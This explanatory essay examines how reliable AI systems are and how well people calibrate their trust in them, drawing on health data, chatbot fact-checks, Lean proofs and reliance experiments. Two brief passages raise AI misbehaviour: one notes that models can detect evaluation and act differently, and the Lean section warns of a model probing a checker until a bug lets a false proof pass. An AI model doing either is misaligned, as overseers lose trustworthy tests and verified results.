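Even a well-chosen sample becomes outdated. Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use, and it can make the system less accurate even if no one changes it. Hatherley gives several causes in healthcare. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same information arrives in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area and bring different patterns of disease. Or a celebrity may announce that they have a rare condition, and many more people ask their doctors about it.

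The celebrity's announcement can make a figure stop applying even if the system handles each kind of patient as well as before, for the same reason that most alarms are false when faults are rare. Consider a system that is right about 95 percent of people with the condition and 95 percent of people without it. If an influx of worried but healthy people reduces the share of patients who have the condition from one in ten to one in a hundred, the share of positive results that are correct falls from 68 to 16 percent. A doctor who had learned to take a positive result seriously would now mostly be alarming people who don't have the condition.

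The facts a chatbot is asked about can change after it is tested. The consumer group Which? found that ChatGPT directed people looking for lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. A test run while the service existed would have counted that answer as correct.

Recent models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so their behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

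### When the model changes

Developers deal with dataset shift by retraining their systems on newer data, but the old reliability figure then applies to a system no longer in use. Hatherley cites findings that adding data can lower accuracy overall or for the group the model serves worst, and that changing the order of the training data can produce a substantially different model. He describes a doctor who enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses, the newer of which isn't necessarily better. If two hospitals each retrain a system on their own patients, a doctor who moves from one to the other could get the same disagreement.

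An update can lead users to miss more errors even when it makes a system more accurate. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 kinds of question right, and a user has learned which ten to check. A new version fixes eight of the ten but gets five others wrong, so it gets 93 right. The user still checks the original ten and misses all five new errors, whereas she missed none before the update. Hatherley cites research in which people working with a model performed much worse after updates and recovered as they learned how the new version behaved.

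Users can start learning about the new version sooner if they know about the update. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can replace the model without telling anyone, and users may have no reason to doubt what they have learned about the chatbot. Hatherley explains why this would be a problem but not how often it happens. Outsiders would struggle to detect a small change by testing. To have an 80 percent chance of noticing a drop in accuracy from 95 to 93 percent, they would need to give each version about 2,200 questions.

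### When answers vary from day to day

A chatbot can give different answers to the same question even if nobody updates it. It usually picks each word partly at random from likely candidates, and if it searches the web, it may find different pages. A single round of testing can't show whether a chatbot always gets the same tenth of questions wrong or has a one-in-ten chance of getting each question wrong.

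The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started to test the consistency of leading models by asking them the same questions every day. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and however the question is worded. The benchmark's other criteria are factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on questions that matter to democracy.

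Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reported the first results in October 2026, after ten weeks of daily questions. Staff marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots were reliable and accurate on many questions, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind some of the more sensitive ones.

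The charity also found recurring weaknesses. Chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all four nations. The chatbots did not name their sources consistently. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

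These results are better than those from the charity's earlier trial, in which models made dozens of major errors. In that trial, Full Fact (2026) asked about fake content and false claims circulating online, and several models repeated misinformation before and after the charity published articles about it. Rumours that are only a few days old are probably harder for chatbots than the rules on voter ID, so the difference doesn't show that they improved between the trials.

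Ten weeks of daily answers are good evidence of how stable the chatbots were on these 22 questions, but much weaker evidence about other questions, because asking about voter ID 70 times doesn't test how they answer questions about parking fines. Even a perfect record on 22 randomly chosen questions would only put the share of questions with errors below about 13 percent.

Variation can help a user spot errors, because an answer that changes when she asks again is more likely to be wrong. Yona and colleagues define a model's internal confidence as the share of repeated answers that don't contradict the one it gave. A related method, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, had an average AUROC of 0.79 in one of the studies they reviewed. But asking again can't expose an error that the model makes every time. If a chatbot gives a woman in Scotland the English rule every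 day for ten weeks, repeating the question will only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

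## How reliable a system must be before relying on it makes sense

Suppose a woman in Scotland who is moving out asks a chatbot how much notice she has to give her landlord. She knows, as most users do not, that it gets 90 percent of such questions right. Whether she should act on the answer without checking it depends on how much a right answer would help her, how much a wrong one would harm her, and how well she would manage without the chatbot.

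Let *p* be the success rate on questions like hers, *B* the gain from a right answer and *L* the loss from a wrong one. *V* is what doing the task herself is worth, after allowing for her time and her own mistakes. An unchecked answer is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is more than *V* when

$$p > \frac{V + L}{B + L}$$

Suppose *B* is £10 and *V* is £6. If a wrong answer only means writing to the landlord again, *L* might be £10, and the threshold is 16/20, or 80 percent. If a wrong answer would cost her £90 in extra rent, the threshold is 96/100, or 96 percent. The chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, so it is reliable enough in the first case but not in the second.

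The threshold also depends on the person. A housing lawyer who can find the rule in a minute might have a *V* of £9, and should want 95 percent even when a mistake costs only £10. Someone with no other way of finding out has a *V* of zero and needs only 50 percent. So two people can reasonably disagree about using the same chatbot for the same question. (*V* would really fall a little as the stakes rise, because people make mistakes too. If the woman herself is wrong one time in 100, the 96 percent becomes about 95.)

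People seem to take the stakes into account. Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a right answer matters a lot, as with an email to their boss, than when it matters little, as with judging the mood of a tweet.

### What checking is worth

The woman could also check the answer before acting on it. Assume that a check costs *c* and catches every error, and that she does the task herself whenever she finds one. Her average result is then *pB* + (1 − *p*)*V* − *c*. Compared with unchecked use, she gets *V* instead of losing *L* each time the chatbot is wrong, so checking is better when

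$$(1 - p)(V + L) > c$$

Checking must also be better than ignoring the chatbot, which it is when *p*(*B* − *V*) is greater than *c*. The table gives her average result in pounds if a check costs £1.

| Success rate | Cost of a mistake | Does it herself | Uses the answer unchecked | Checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 8 | 8.6 |
| 90% | 90 | 6 | 0 | 8.6 |
| 97% | 10 | 6 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
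| 97% | 90 | 6 | 7 | 8.9 |

With checks this cheap, asking the chatbot is worthwhile if it is right more than 25 percent of the time, even for someone who hardly ever trusts it. But if a check costs £4 or more, using the chatbot and checking its answer is no better than doing the task herself, so she again has to choose between using it unchecked and not using it at all.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches only a share φ of them, its advantage over unchecked use shrinks to φ(1 − *p*)(*V* + *L*) − *c*. In the second row of the table, if she catches only half of the errors, her average result falls from £8.60 to £3.80, which is better than using the answer unchecked but worse than the £6 she would get by finding the rule herself. She would have to catch about 73 percent of the errors for the chatbot to be worth using.

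### When workers choose how much to check

At work, the person who decides whether to check an AI's output is often not the one most harmed by a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to give a task to an AI and how much effort to put into checking the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. When she finds an error, she redoes the task and may get it wrong herself.

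A worker in this model does the task manually, delegates it without checking, or delegates it and checks. Her average payoff changes linearly with how often she delegates, so except at an exact tie she does best by always delegating or never delegating. Two workers with nearly the same skills can therefore behave very differently.

In the example that Huang and colleagues use for their charts, the worker is right 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to her and 26 to her employer. Delegating without checking lowers her expected payoff by 10 percent of 14, or 1.4 units, but saves her the effort of doing the task. If she is no good at spotting the AI's errors and the task takes 2 units of effort, she gains 0.6 by delegating. Her employer bears 30 percent of the cost of her effort, so it saves 0.6 units but loses 2.6 from the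 extra failures, even though she has made no mistake about the AI.

A more accurate AI can lower the overall success rate. For example, a worker might succeed at a task 75 percent of the time with 1 unit of effort, but be unable to spot the AI's errors. She does the task herself while the AI is right 65 percent of the time. If the AI improves to 70 percent, delegating takes only 0.7 units of effort, so she hands the task over and the success rate drops to 70 percent.

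Huang and colleagues also consider workers who misjudge the AI's accuracy. If workers believe it is right 70 percent of the time when the true figure is 65, more of them delegate too much, and the quality of work falls for a wider range of workers. The worker with the 1-unit task would now delegate it and end up 0.4 units worse off. If workers believe the figure is 60 percent, more of them work manually, which reduces both the gains and the losses from AI. The worker with the 2-unit task would do it herself, forgoing her gain of 0.6 units but benefiting her employer.

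In a second model, overestimating AI is also more dangerous than underestimating it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, consider workers who divide a limited amount of effort among projects. When the AI improves, they take on more projects and put less effort into each. Workers who overestimate the AI cut their effort too far, and over some range of AI sizes, a larger AI reduces what they and the AI achieve together. Workers who underestimate it still benefit from a larger AI, but more slowly.

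Neither result is evidence about how actual workers behave. However, Huang and colleagues show how one could estimate the model's numbers from data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 15 and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 14. This is what we would expect if the clinician were trading accuracy for time, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance.

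### Why following should not match accuracy

Calibrated trust rises and falls with a system's reliability, but unless people have some way of telling which advice is wrong, they should not follow an AI 80 percent of the time just because it is right 80 percent of the time.

Suppose an AI is right in 80 percent of cases and a user in 60 percent, and she can't tell when the AI is right. If she always follows the AI, she is right 80 percent of the time. If she follows it in four cases out of five, picked at random, she is right 76 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), because her chance of being right falls from 80 to 60 percent in each case she decides herself. A user who is right 85 percent of the time should never follow this AI if she can't tell when it is right.

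She should estimate the AI's accuracy at 80 percent but follow its advice every time. An experiment could easily miss this difference. If participants followed the advice in 70 percent of cases when the AI was right 70 percent of the time, and in 90 percent of cases when it was right 90 percent of the time, their reliance would look well calibrated. But if they were right 60 percent of the time alone and followed advice at random, they would be 3 percentage points less accurate with each system than if they had always followed it.

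Someone who relies on an AI still has a reason to work through some cases herself, because doing so can help her notice if the AI gets worse. She can compare her answers with the AI's and look into the differences, but she doesn't have to act on her own weaker answers.

The same reasoning applies to the threshold for unchecked use. If a user's threshold is 80 percent, she makes the right choice even if she believes the chatbot is right 85 percent of the time when the true figure is 92. If her belief puts her on the wrong side of the threshold, her average loss is the distance between the true rate and the threshold, multiplied by *B* + *L*. Relying on a system that is 2 points below the threshold costs her an average of 40p when a mistake costs £10, and £2 when it costs £90. The accuracy of her trust matters most when the stakes are high and the system is far below the threshold.

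### Relying too much and failing to tell cases apart

People usually have some idea of which advice to doubt. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues distinguish between the loss from following an AI too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Common reliance metrics combine the two losses.

Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as how often she switches to the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They compare her actual result with two ideals. The first is the best result a perfectly rational person could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case, given the same information. The second is the best result a rational person could reach with the same reliance level as hers. Her reliance loss is the gap between the two ideals, and her discrimination loss is the gap between the second ideal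 and her actual result.

The earlier comparison was between a user who always follows the AI and a selective user, who sides with it in 30 of their 44 disagreements and gets 78 of 100 decisions right. If the available information is good enough to settle every disagreement correctly, the best possible result is 92 of 100.

| | Selective user | Always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 78 | 80 |
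| Reliance level | 68% | 100% |
| Best possible result at that level | 90 | 80 |
| Reliance loss | 2 | 12 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 0 |

The AI is right in 32 of the 44 disagreements, so ideally a user would follow it in 73 percent of them. The selective user follows it about that often. Telling her to trust it a bit more would gain her at most 2 correct answers, unless she also got better at picking the cases. The follower's loss comes entirely from relying on the AI too much. But if nothing in the cases helps anyone tell good advice from bad, the best possible result falls to 80 and the follower loses nothing.

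Guo and colleagues applied the framework to earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow it somewhat too often, but that this accounted for very little of their loss in performance. Nearly all of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so lowering people's overall trust in the AI would hardly have helped.

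In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with help from an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Every group did worse than it would have by always following the AI, and even an ideal reasoner would have gained little from the participants' opinions.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how much an ideal reasoner could have known. For their main results, Guo and colleagues assumed that the ideal reasoner knew everything in each experiment's data, which overstates how well it could do when nearly every case is different. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, so the pattern is probably real even if the size of the losses is uncertain.

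### When a machine can check the answer

Some mathematical proofs take very little effort to check. Lean is a programming language in which people, and now AI models, can write proofs as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of new results from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, there were 722 papers, and about 45 percent came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

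Even a low success rate can be enough here. If a check costs 10p and *B* − *V* is still £4, a model is worth using when it finds a correct proof more than one time in 40. Nobody has to trust the model or understand how it found the proof. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) describes 1.9 million lines of Lean that nobody could sensibly read line by line. Lean's kernel checks them by the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote them.

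The checks take little human attention, though they can take a lot of computing. Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The author's own machine ran out of memory, so the author had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to compile the proof.

### What a proof checker leaves to trust

The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous conjecture about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it because of a kernel bug. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by the forum user skybrian, quotes the developers as saying they released a fix an hour after someone reported the bug. According to Lean's release notes, a separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug but had another, so a malicious proof could have exploited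 both. An honest mistake is very unlikely to exploit both bugs, but a model that tries everything until a checker accepts its proof is more of a worry, which is a good reason to have several independent checkers.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but the proof factored the expression wrongly. When they asked the chatbot to write the argument in Lean, it returned a correct proof with the right factors. They also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For example, one estimate in the paper is stronger than the closest one in the code. They don't claim that OpenAI's paper is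 wrong, and the code still proves the theorem, but a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step.

The biggest remaining question is usually whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. That mistake would be noticed because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes one about the physics of gases, which a human reviewer caught. Lean had accepted it, but it was true only trivially, because a class of functions it referred to contained just the zero function.

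Sometimes the code proves less than a reader might assume. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed it did. *ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) examined ten projects in a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. Five were labelled "Proved", but only three of these established the full claim, and the other two covered special cases.

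Reading the statement takes an expert a minute in simple cases and far longer in others. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. As of November 2026, Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully. AI agents wrote all of the code for a theorem from quantum complexity theory, and *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that the team, with an author of the original paper, traced every definition in the statement down to Lean's basic terms.

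AI can also help compare statements, but then its reliability matters again. Mickus and Petkevičius cite a test in which nearly 18 percent of the statements that Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted were weaker than the originals. GPT-6 Sol accepted no weakened statements but recognised only about half of the faithful ones. A mathematician could use GPT-6 Sol to shorten the list of statements to read. Relying on Gemini's approval alone would make sense only if a wrong theorem in the library did very little harm.

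## Where trust and reliability come apart

Most AI answers can't be checked automatically the way a formal proof can. Someone who asks a chatbot about a rash or a court ruling usually has only the text to go by, and a wrong answer can read just as well as a right one. To find out how well people judge such answers, researchers have to measure trust and accuracy on the same answers. Most of these experiments used older models, so their error rates are out of date, but people probably still read answers in much the same way.

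### Confidence in right and wrong answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 Americans to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with the model's answer and explanation. GPT-3.5 (from 2022) and PaLM 2 (from 2023) answered multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, and GPT-4o-mini (from 2024) answered trivia questions. The researchers also recorded the model's confidence, the probability it assigned internally to its answer, which users don't normally see.

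Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. The explanations therefore conveyed little of the information the models had about which answers to doubt. People who thought they knew a subject well were not detectably better at judging answers about it.

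On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 got only 55 percent of them right and PaLM 2 got 50 percent. Someone who expected a model to do as well as it does on an ordinary mix of questions would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because a wide range of confidence should make that easier.

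In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. They were long, short or missing. People believed the answers more when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The longer explanations didn't help people spot errors, as the AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

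Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. People estimated the model's accuracy more closely in these cases and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But their own answers were no more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer without knowing a better one, and they couldn't look one up as they could outside a laboratory. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants who chose a different answer from the model's were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of the same questions.

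### Medical answers that doctors doubted

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer them. GPT-3, a model from 2020, answered each question, and four physicians judged whether its answers were accurate. The researchers then selected 30 GPT-3 answers that the physicians considered accurate, 30 that they considered inaccurate, and 30 answers by HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing whether a doctor or an AI had written them.

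| Average rating | Accurate AI answers | Inaccurate AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Understood the answer (out of 5) | 4.58 | 4.48 | 3.97 |

The inaccurate answers scored about as well as the doctors' answers. They scored slightly higher on validity and trust, but those differences could be due to chance. In a separate experiment, 98 people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer and were right about half of the time.

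Some of the public's trust in the "inaccurate" answers may have been deserved, because the label may well have been too harsh. Four physicians answered yes, maybe or no to whether each answer was accurate. One yes and three maybes put an answer in the inaccurate group, even though no physician had rejected it. These physicians also seem to have known that an AI wrote the answers. When six other physicians rated AI and doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy, whereas three of the original four rated the AI's answers lower. The two groups consisted of different people, so knowing the source may not fully explain the difference in their ratings.

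There is stronger evidence that accuracy has little effect on the public's trust. Lay readers' trust differed by only 0.2 points out of 5 between the answers physicians judged better and those they judged worse.

### News answers and a disputed survey figure

In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters checked more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated the work and the BBC led it. According to EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), 45 percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, 31 percent had serious sourcing problems and 20 percent had major problems with accuracy. EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) describes a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user. In one of its examples,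 Copilot wrote that Sweden had not yet joined NATO. It accurately cited a Canadian news story, but the story was from 2023 and Sweden joined in 2024.

On the day the results came out, the BBC also published a survey of how British people see AI news summaries. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, according to *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a notice from AIB, a broadcasters' trade association. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* also reports that more than a third trust AI summaries, and that 42 percent of adults trust the original news outlet less if an AI answer based on it contains errors. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, probably confused these two figures when it reported that 42 percent of adults "completely trust" AI to produce accurate summaries.

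The survey asked about accuracy, so the third of adults who trusted AI summaries are better compared with the 20 percent of answers that had major accuracy problems than with the 45 percent. Even this comparison doesn't show that a third of the country trusts AI too much, because whether that error rate is acceptable depends on what a person does with the news. People who trusted the summaries and people who did not could both have had an accurate idea of the error rate. Summarising an article may also be easier than answering a question about current events, so summaries may contain fewer errors.

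Trust in particular assistants doesn't closely follow their records either. The EBU found significant issues in 76 percent of Gemini's answers. If each assistant gave about the same number of answers, the other three averaged roughly 35 percent. Yet when people in several countries were surveyed for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), more trusted Gemini (18 percent) than Copilot (12 percent), while 29 percent trusted ChatGPT. Familiarity may matter more than performance, and readers who never open the links won't notice Gemini's poor sourcing.

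Trust can also go wrong when a chatbot garbles a newspaper's accurate report, because some readers will think less of the newspaper. The 42 percent figure, correctly attributed, refers to this problem.

### Following planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Most participants could consult GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in a chat window. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, at random, with a short, confident explanation. The errors therefore don't measure GPT-4o's reliability, and a newer model with the same instructions would presumably have misled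 people just as well.

In the first of three experiments, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants with a chatbot opened the chat for just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 93 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent. People without a chatbot solved 46 percent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71 percent when it was set to give correct advice and 32 percent when it was set to give wrong advice, including puzzles where they never opened the chat.

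Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. The 80 percent figure overstates the surrender, because the planted errors were tempting answers that many people would have given anyway. Participants gave no answer of their own before seeing the advice, so the 80 percent includes some answers that would have been wrong without it. The fall from 46 to 32 percent is a better measure of the harm. It means wrong advice led participants to miss about three in ten of the questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

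Participants with access to the chatbot solved roughly 51 percent of the puzzles on average, 5 points more than people working alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. If people had behaved the same way whatever its accuracy, the chatbot would have lowered their scores only if it had been wrong on nearly two-thirds of the puzzles. It raised confidence from 65 to 77 percent, a larger increase than in scores. People without the chatbot were already overconfident by about 20 points, and the chatbot added another 6.

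In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected wrong advice 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the others. They also followed right advice slightly more often, at 92 percent compared with 88 percent. If they had simply become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have followed right advice less often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

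The money and feedback also made people better at the puzzles. On one puzzle without the chatbot, 64 percent of this group found the right answer, compared with 42 percent of the others. With a chatbot that was wrong half of the time, this group solved 63 percent of the puzzles, so having it did not help them on average. The others improved from 42 to 50 percent.

In the first experiment, each additional standard deviation of trust in AI, as measured by a questionnaire, multiplied the odds of following wrong advice by about 3.5. People who did well on a short reasoning test were better at resisting wrong advice. In the second experiment, which put some people under time pressure, people with more trust followed the chatbot more in general. It makes sense that trust affects how much advice people take, while reasoning ability affects whether they notice a mistake.

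### Rejecting advice that is usually right

People sometimes trust machines too little. In experiments published in 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts and some mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

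Four years later, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. People gave the same numerical advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Experienced forecasters, however, discounted the algorithm's advice more than the public did and were less accurate as a result. The two findings are compatible because most people in the later experiments had not watched the algorithm make mistakes.

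People also make both errors at work, rejecting good AI advice and following bad advice. Qi and Wang cite one study in which retail managers overrode a tool's pricing recommendations because they didn't trust it, though the recommendations would have raised revenue. They cite another in which wrong AI outputs led radiologists to misdiagnose cases they would otherwise have got right.

*Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025) found that people rejected good AI advice about lies. In the experiment, 373 people read short statements about operations, car accidents and missed work deadlines. Half of the statements were partly made up. Participants saw the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector on a scale from certain lie to certain truth, then gave their own on the same scale. The researchers generated the detector's verdicts so that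 they were right either 54 or 89 percent of the time, and told each participant which.

Participants adjusted accusations of lying more than verdicts of truth. When the more accurate detector labelled a statement a lie, they moved its verdict an average of 17 points towards true on a 100-point scale. When it labelled a statement true, they moved the verdict only about 3 points towards a lie. With the less accurate detector, the shifts were 22 and 8 points. Participants moved furthest from the most confident accusations.

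Part of that last result is arithmetic, because a very confident accusation sits near the end of the scale and almost anyone who disagrees will choose something milder. But very confident verdicts of truth sit near the other end, and people didn't depart significantly further from these verdicts as they became more confident. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume others are honest unless something makes them suspicious, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences. Participants who rated their own ability to detect lies highly also departed further from the detector.

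Changing the verdicts made them worse. The accurate detector's verdicts had an AUROC of 0.90 for separating lies from truths, but its users' verdicts had only 0.76. Reluctance to accuse can't explain this fall. AUROC depends only on the order of the verdicts, so it would have stayed at 0.90 if everyone had moved every accusation by the same amount in the same direction without changing the order. Participants changed the order based on their own impressions. Some of the fall could come from people using the scale differently, but people are barely better than chance at spotting lies, so their impressions probably added mostly noise. In an earlier experiment that Loconte and colleagues describe, a lie detector was 69 percent accurate alone, but accuracy fell to chance when people could adjust or overrule it.

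### Errors that people see and errors they don't

People who cannot check an answer have to judge it by other features. In the experiments with GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries, these included length and stated confidence. People also use fluency, since an answer that is easy to follow feels more likely to be right. Shekar and colleagues' participants found the AI's answers easier to understand than the doctors', whether or not the AI's were accurate. Length can't explain the ratings in that study, because the AI's answers were no longer than the doctors'. One doctor's reply began "2 difficulties with: this question", which doesn't inspire confidence even if the medical advice is good.

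These cues are reasonable to use with people, because a colleague who can explain something clearly and at length has usually understood it. But a language model can write a clear paragraph for any answer, including a wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training makes the problem worse, because developers train models on people's choices between answers and people tend to prefer long, detailed ones. They also suspect that once a model has written an answer, it continues with whatever text best fits that answer, which produces a confident case for it. They did not test either explanation.

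Confident wording doesn't always persuade people. Users resisted the lie detector's most confident accusations the most. They strongly expected people to tell the truth, and a number on a scale gave them no reason to change that expectation.

Users can also learn from a system's errors, but only from those they notice. Suppose one assistant gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its user notices only two of the ten errors because the rest look plausible. Another gets 98 right, and its two errors are obvious. Each user has noticed two errors in 100 answers, so they could reasonably trust the assistants equally, although the first makes five times as many errors.

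How much a single visible error should lower a user's trust depends on what else the user knows. If she expects a tool to be right 90 percent of the time because it was right in nine of her first ten attempts, one more error lowers its record to nine out of eleven, or 82 percent. If her expectation comes from a careful test of 1,000 cases, one more error should hardly change it. A new user who reacts strongly to a mistake may therefore be reasoning well. The participants in the 2015 experiments are harder to defend, because they had seen the model beat the person they chose instead.

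People who give up on a tool also can't find out that they were wrong about it. A manager who rejects a recommended price never learns what it would have earned. Qi and Wang cite a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't rely on it often enough.

Accepting wrong advice can also hide the error. Someone who follows a chatbot's mistaken rule about pension contributions may not find out for twenty years. Even experienced people can misjudge results that they see quickly and often. In an experiment by the research group METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools from early 2025 to make them more than 20 percent faster. They took 19 percent longer, and afterwards still believed the tools had saved them time. Qi and Wang use this as an example of how AI can disappoint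 in practice. The slowdown doesn't describe today's tools, but the programmers' failure to notice it has little to do with the age of the software.

Driverless cars have both problems, because their errors are very visible and a passenger hardly ever experiences one. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash every million miles and driverless cars have one every five million. A person who rides 5,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash once every 200 years on average with human drivers and once every 1,000 years with driverless cars, so she couldn't tell from her own rides which is safer.

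She therefore has to rely on statistics or on the news, which reports crashes and ignores uneventful trips. Even at the safer rate, a fleet that drives five million miles a week would have about one injury crash a week, enough to provide plenty of footage for someone who already has doubts. Refusing to ride doesn't prove she has the crash rate wrong, since she may dislike giving up control or want a driver she can blame. But if she refuses because of a video of one crash, she is relying on evidence that would exist whether or not the cars were safer than people.

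### Whether people trust AI too much

Several of these experiments counted how often people accepted an AI's output when it was right and when it was wrong. The table lists them alongside the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which participants judged whether reviews were fake.

| Experiment | What the percentages count | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, first experiment | Advice followed after opening the chat | 93% | 80% |
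| Puzzles, no pay for right answers or feedback | The same | 88% | 80% |
| Puzzles, with pay for right answers and feedback | The same | 92% | 58% |
| Medical answers | Answers judged valid | 95% | 87% |
| Hotel reviews, no explanations | Switches to the AI's verdict after disagreeing | 30% | 28% |

The levels aren't directly comparable, because people who open a chat window already want help, whereas the hotel figures include only cases where the person had first reached a different verdict from the AI's. Still, people accepted most of the output in some experiments and rejected most of it in another. A general claim that people trust AI too much doesn't fit the hotel reviews or the lie detector. It doesn't fit the puzzles very well either, because people who used a chatbot that was wrong half of the time did slightly better than people without one.

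The small gap between the two columns is much more consistent. People accepted right output only 2 to 13 points more often than wrong output, except when they had money at stake and immediate feedback. Steyvers and colleagues' participants were also close to guessing. Poor ability to tell right output from wrong therefore describes these results better than over-trust or under-trust, and it helps explain why researchers can find both. People who can't tell good advice from bad will accept too many errors if they follow most of it and reject too many good answers if they follow little of it.

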